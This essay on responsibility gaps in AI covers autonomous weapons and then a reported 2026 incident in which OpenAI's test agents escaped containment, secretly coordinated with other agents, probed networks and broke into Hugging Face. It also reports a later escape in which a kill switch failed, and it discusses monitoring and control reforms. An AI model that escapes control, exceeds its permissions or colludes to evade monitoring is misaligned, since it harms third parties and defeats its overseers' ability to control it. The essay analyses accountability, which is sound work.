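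In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) extend accountability along the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the businesses that build applications on it and the people who use them. They imagine a government agency that buys a system to spot security threats in public messages. The agency gradually starts monitoring the whole population, and its analysts find prompts that make the model infer people's political views. An auditor who examined only the application's developer could miss both problems. They propose that each company document the limits of what it supplies, make binding contractual promises to the next company in the chain, and keep monitoring the results after release. Users who deliberately get around the safeguards would be responsible for doing so.

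The danger is that responsibility then shifts down the chain to people with little power. Percy and d'Avila Garcez recognise this in their example of a therapist who supervises several chatbots at once and has to take over whenever one produces an alarming reply. Much like the operator in Tyler, the therapist has little control but gets the blame if something goes wrong. They also admit that dominant companies could capture a system that relies on contracts and private auditors.

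### Matthias and Sparrow on machines that nobody can predict

The Therac-25's code contained a specific error that a careful reviewer might have found. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that the makers and operators of learning machines are "in principle" unable to predict what they will do, because the machines' behaviour depends on what they learn after leaving the factory. He concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such a machine does, since we hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

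Even before machine learning, makers could not fully predict how their software would behave. A US Food and Drug Administration official wrote in 1987 that testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on an operator's exact timing, as Leveson and Turner report. Learning adds the possibility of a harmful act that cannot be traced to any faulty step, because everyone followed good practice and the machine still learned something dangerous. Even so, Matthias overreaches when he says that makers cannot be *liable* either. Strict liability does not depend on foreseeing the particular harm, and a legislature can impose it on learning machines as it can on other products.

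The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon, one that selects its own targets, deliberately bombing soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmer.** If the makers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk by using it. And the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices are those of its programmers.
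- **The commander.** The commander sent the weapon out but did not choose the target, and could not have known that it would choose this one.
- **The machine.** Sparrow thinks that whoever is responsible must be a possible object of punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.

Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong.

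Some writers are more open to the third candidate. Percy and d'Avila Garcez say that sufficiently autonomous AI agents will need to be held accountable much as other users are. This conflicts less with Sparrow's view than it seems to. A company can record what an agent does, require it to give reasons, and restrict or shut it down if it breaks the rules. These measures may prevent further harm, but they do not show that the agent deserves blame. Cooper and colleagues deny that it could deserve blame, because a computer's choices lack the deliberate intention that moral agency requires. Anyone who thought an AI system had intentions and could suffer would have to reconsider both objections. For present weapons, blaming the machine would mainly be a way to avoid blaming people.

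The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the culpability gap, which arises when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. A moral accountability gap arises when the people involved cannot explain to others what they did and why, and a public accountability gap arises when officials cannot give that explanation to a court or parliament. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who design and use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. These gaps need not occur together. A commander might clearly be to blame for using a weapon recklessly and still be unable to tell an inquiry why it selected a particular target.

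### Replies to the argument

The replies are easiest to compare using a specific case. Suppose an army's tests show that an autonomous drone attacks people it should spare on about one mission in 500, and nobody can predict which missions. The manufacturer reports this figure. A commander who knows the figure sends the drone to a place where enemy troops are likely to surrender, and it kills ten of them as they surrender.

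Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He rejects the assumption that responsibility is a single thing that we either can or cannot assign. We ask people for their reasons, judge what their conduct reveals about them, and impose sanctions. When one of these responses is inappropriate, another may still be available. After the drone's attack, an inquiry can demand the commander's reasons, and the army can withdraw or modify the drone. This largely answers the worry about accountability. It is a weaker answer to Sparrow, who asks whether anyone deserves blame for the deaths, since modifying a drone is not a way of blaming it.

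Maximilian Kiener answers Sparrow more directly, by denying the premise that nobody has enough knowledge and control to be responsible. He argues that AI tends to produce too many responsible people rather than too few. The commander did not know that the drone would kill these ten soldiers, but knew what kind of mistake it made and how often, and decided whether to fly it. Much the same is true of the official who approved the drone and the engineers who judged it ready. On this view, the hard part is dividing responsibility among them, which brings back Thompson's original problem.

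Bart Custers and colleagues made a parallel argument about the law in 2025. Several parties usually have some control over a complex technology, so their duties overlap, and the law could make them jointly and severally liable. A victim could then claim the full amount from any one of them, who would have to recover the others' shares. This would suit the Therac-25 case, where the patient from Marietta sued the hospital, the manufacturer and the service company together. It suits the drone less well, because legal immunity usually prevents people harmed in war from suing the army or its suppliers. The army would have the same immunity if a human pilot had dropped the bomb.

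Joan Llorca Albareda (2025) allows that there may be a gap but denies that AI creates a new kind. If an AI system is not itself an agent, its behaviour results from what many people did, and the gap is a case of many hands. If it is part of a larger agent made up of people and machines, the question is whether a collective can be responsible, which philosophers were debating long before AI. Most real weapons fit one description or the other. But if an engineer built and launched a learning drone alone, there would be no obvious collective, and the engineer still could not predict what the drone would do. Matthias's problem is therefore not quite the same as Thompson's, even if the two usually occur together.

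The lone engineer is a poor example of a responsibility gap, however, because someone who launches a weapon knowing it is unpredictable can be blamed for launching it. The same problem applies to Matthias's argument more generally. Negligent ignorance is no excuse, and makers who plead that nobody could have predicted their machine's behaviour usually knew it was unpredictable when they released it. They may not have known how bad the behaviour could get, so the plea still has some force when a system fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

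Sparrow considered holding the commander responsible, as armies do when artillery shells go astray, but thought this became less fair as weapons made more of their own choices. In the example, however, the fault, if there was any, was in the commander's own decision to send the drone where soldiers were likely to surrender, when waiting or using a different weapon would have put fewer of them at risk.

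The commander is at most reckless, which is a lesser wrong than the murder a soldier would commit by deliberately shooting ten surrendering men. So nobody deserves the blame due to a murderer, even if the killings seem to call for it. And if the commander had good reason to use the drone, perhaps because human soldiers under fire would have made the same mistake more often, there may be nobody to blame at all. The army would still owe the families an explanation and arguably compensation, as it would if a carefully aimed shell had killed the ten men.

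## Who answers for an AI company's failures: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody ordered the attack, just as nobody ordered the imaginary drone to kill surrendering soldiers. But the drone's commander made a single decision, knowing the risk, whereas different people at OpenAI saw different warning signs over about six weeks, and several of them may have been able to stop the tests.

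### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI gave the dates in a technical report that August. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate from it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents had turned an internal service into a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and closed the routes they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July.

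Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach, and it disclosed this publicly a day later.

| Who | What they knew | Could they have stopped the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Team that noticed an agent's behaviour, late May | An agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Unclear, because OpenAI has not said what authority they had or whom they told |
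| Staff on call, 27 June | Agents in a test had built a message board and were using the service to probe the network | Probably that run, though they may only have been advising |
| Responders, 5 July | An intruder had administrator-level control of the service | They could take the service offline, but it is unclear whether they could keep the tests from resuming |
| Leaders responsible for incident response, 5–7 July | There was a serious compromise, but they did not know of the message board or grasp its significance | Probably |
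| Whoever restarted the tests, 7 July | Unclear | Yes, by waiting |
| Chief executive and board | Unclear for the period before 20 July | Yes, if they had known |

The people who knew most about the agents' behaviour may have lacked the power to stop the tests, and the leaders who probably had that power did not know about the message board. Thompson expected this pattern in any search for the officials behind a structural defect.

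### Cause, knowledge and freedom

Whoever restarted the tests on 7 July most clearly meets the causal condition, since the break-in happened during those tests. There is also no sign that this person was compelled. OpenAI could have waited, and after the break-in it blocked the test entirely. We cannot judge what this person knew. If they had heard only that the security hole was closed, they made an understandable mistake, but if they also knew that agents had been cooperating to get around their restrictions, they took a serious risk with other people's computers. The technical report states only that "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7". Like "Information was not shared" in the report on the September 11 attacks, this wording does not identify the decision-maker.

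The staff on call are a harder case. Stopping one run in June might not have prevented a break-in by agents in other runs two weeks later, so they may fail the "but for" test for the break-in itself. It helps to describe the outcome more narrowly, as the leaders' ignorance of the message board when the tests resumed. The staff on call helped cause that ignorance if they kept their findings to themselves, but not if they reported them and someone else failed to pass them on.

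The staff on call also have a partial excuse. The test was supposed to measure how well models could hack, so hacking may not have looked alarming. OpenAI promised only afterwards to clarify who decides when to pause or end such activity. Like the crew that misread the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon, the staff had to interpret an odd result without clear rules, so whoever should have written those rules is partly at fault.

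The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge the team that noticed an agent's behaviour in May. Its members did their job if they raised the alarm and nobody listened, but if they told no one, they missed the earliest chance to prevent the break-in.

The people who responded on 5 July are hard to fault. They took the service offline the same day, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. The agents then found another flaw that nobody had known about. At most, the responders can be faulted for concentrating on fixing the first flaw and not asking why agents kept looking for flaws.

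Their leaders can plead ignorance, but it excuses them only if it was not negligent. The stakes were high because these tests measured the hacking ability of some of OpenAI's most capable models, with certain safeguards deliberately switched off. A leader who learns of a serious compromise during such tests should ask whether anyone has seen something similar, and the staff on call had seen something similar eight days earlier. Unless the leaders asked and got a wrong answer, their ignorance looks negligent.

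An earlier decision may matter more than any of these. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system the company had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has not said whether someone decided to leave the tests unmonitored or nobody was asked to consider it.

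OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". The change matters because "should have" admits that people fell short of what OpenAI could expect of them, not just that they had a chance to act, although it doesn't identify them. The post also describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is true of the break-in, but people decided to restart the tests and chose where to run the monitors, so blaming the agents would leave out much of what went wrong.

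### California sues the company, Florida also sues its chief executive

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, on 16 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about safety. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

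According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI can reply that the agents used flaws nobody had known about, but a company can foresee a break-in without foreseeing its exact route. By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, cooperate without permission and probe the network, and had found a compromised internal service. Together, these were good grounds for expecting more trouble.

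But perhaps no single employee had put them together. If so, the attack may have been foreseeable to the company but not to any of its members, which would be a gap in van de Poel's sense. The gap would cover only blame for the attack itself. Individuals could still be to blame for smaller failures, such as not passing on a warning or not asking for one.

A court can decide California's suit without settling that, because the state seeks remedies against the company. It wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The court orders could matter more than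 the fines. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by the whole community. If a court agreed, it could make the company change how it runs its tests.

Thompson would approve of that aim but would worry that the employees who made the decisions might never have to explain them. The suit could indirectly make them do so if it goes far enough for lawyers to question the employees, but it might settle before they testify, as in the Therac-25 case.

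On 1 June, before the break-in, Florida sued the same two corporate defendants over harms to ChatGPT users, but also sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. This was the first suit by a state against Altman and his company, according to Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). Florida alleges that OpenAI ignored safety warnings and released ChatGPT knowing it was harmful. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), the state's claims include negligence, deceptive trade practices and violations of product liability law, and it seeks civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13.

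Whether it is fair to name Altman depends on what Florida can prove. If he personally chose to release a product after hearing that it was dangerous, he is responsible for that choice. If the case rests on his position at the top, it relies on the hierarchical answer that Thompson rejected and could punish Altman for failures he knew nothing about. So far there is little public basis for naming him over the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI has not published what he knew before 20 July.

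Criminal law would be harder to use. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says that the law on hacking by AI is unclear and that the offence requires someone to hack a website *knowingly*. On the public evidence, no one at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. That would be a good reason not to convict anyone of hacking, but civil liability and the duty to explain can still apply.

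Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for an explanation and something like compensation, which it could provide without anyone first establishing who was to blame. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

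OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri also said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

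The complaint about being singled out is a weak defence of what OpenAI did, though it may have some force if other labs ran equally risky tests and were luckier. If every lab knew that its models might misbehave, OpenAI can hardly say the risk was unexpected. The shared problem of misbehaving models also does not explain why OpenAI ran these tests without its monitors or restarted them on 7 July.

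### "A rival would build it anyway"

A broader excuse is that refusing to build such systems would achieve nothing, because someone else would build them. In August, OpenAI came close to stating this premise: "Many external models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities." OpenAI meant this as a warning to prepare for attacks, but others could easily use it as an excuse.

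As an excuse, the claim that a rival would have built an equally capable model is Thompson's excuse from alternative cause, and it fails for the reason he gives. It also does not fit this case, because even a rival with such a model would not have restarted OpenAI's tests on 7 July. Without OpenAI's decisions, Hugging Face would not have suffered this break-in, though it might have suffered another later.

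A lab might argue instead that a rival would do *worse*. This is a justification, not an excuse, because the lab accepts responsibility for building the system and claims it was right to do so. Suppose two labs can build the same model, but only the first tests its models carefully. The first lab might reduce total harm by staying ahead, particularly if customers then use its model and other companies copy its precautions.

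This argument can succeed, but it depends on facts that the lab is poorly placed to judge. The rival must be close behind and less careful, and the lab must not speed the rival up by racing it. Every lab has a reason to think itself the careful one, and they cannot all be right. An incident like this one is evidence against that lab's claim to be careful, although we can infer little from it about how other labs would have done. Even if the lab were right about its rivals, that would justify only building the model, and the lab would still need a separate reason for testing it without monitors.

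Competition may still limit what a lab can reasonably do alone. OpenAI has argued that a lab that holds back by itself can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That risk is real, but it doesn't force a lab to keep going. Like Aristotle's sea captain, OpenAI still had a choice, and it paused some of its training after the break-in and accepted the delay.

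The argument from competition also gives labs a forward-looking responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand say that individuals who cannot solve climate change alone may have to help bring about a collective agreement, and the same reasoning applies to labs. OpenAI has proposed that labs agree on limits and that each lab show its safeguards are adequate before passing one. It has also pledged to seek international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that means slower progress. A lab that works seriously for such an agreement has a better answer to its critics than one that only points to its rivals. But the proposal does not set an exact threshold, so it does not yet commit OpenAI to stopping at any particular point.

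### The outside inquiry

Thompson wants overseers who are independent and knowledgeable, and whom everyone can identify. The outside inquiry into the agents' behaviour met the second requirement and partly met the first. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the inquiry and published their own report. They did not work for OpenAI, but they depended on it for access.

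The larger limitation was that they investigated only the models' alignment, meaning whether the models pursued the goals OpenAI intended and why they departed from them. Their task did not include establishing which employees knew about the message board or who approved the restart. The security company CrowdStrike also checked OpenAI's main findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

OpenAI investigated its own staff, and said in August that it was still reviewing how they had handled the early signals. The oil spill commission, by contrast, examined the companies' decisions from outside. California's attorney general may be better placed to do that here than METR and Redwood Research, since he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. But his office is now suing the company, so it has an interest in what an investigation finds.

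### New rules and old committees

Some of OpenAI's reforms directly address the failures of May to July. The company promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the alert of 27 June counted as severe, this rule would have required the staff who investigated it to pause the run, rather than let it continue because they saw no reason to stop.

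OpenAI also built a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to do so even if the system itself goes down. The main problem in June was that the staff on call decided not to intervene, rather than how quickly they could stop the model. But a reliable way to stop a model matters too. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on 20 September another internal model escaped from a restricted training environment and the "kill switch" failed. After July, OpenAI could not claim to be unaware of that kind of risk.

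These rules assign responsibility for handling the next incident. Thompson's design responsibility would also include defects in the structure, such as a set of dangerous tests that no monitor covers. At OpenAI, that responsibility seems to belong to the bodies that oversee safety. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

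The advisory group should know the company well, but its members work for the leaders they advise. The board committee is more independent but further from daily work, so it depends on staff to tell it what is going wrong. This is the conflict Thompson saw between independence and knowledge. OpenAI has not said whether either body heard about the message board before the break-in.

It is also doubtful that their duties covered these tests. The *Preparedness Framework* barred OpenAI from releasing a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, but required safeguards during development only for models that reached the higher "Critical" level. The model that carried out most of the break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the framework required safeguards during its testing only if it counted as "Critical".

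A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, covers models OpenAI releases and internal models only in some cases. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The break-in, in which the agents accessed five customer datasets, was far below both thresholds.

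If nobody had a formal duty to oversee internal tests, some of the blame should shift from the staff on call to the people who drew up the frameworks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after California sued, widened the company's approach to cover models during research as well as after release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such a document would help with the problem of many hands if a particular person had to sign it, because an inquiry could then ask that person what they knew.

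California had already tried to create an overseer for OpenAI. When Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It is unclear whether "each model" includes a prototype that never leaves the company. If it does, the committee's members had a duty to ask about this one, and California can ask them whether they did. Otherwise, the officials who negotiated the agreement, one of whom is now suing OpenAI, share responsibility for the omission.
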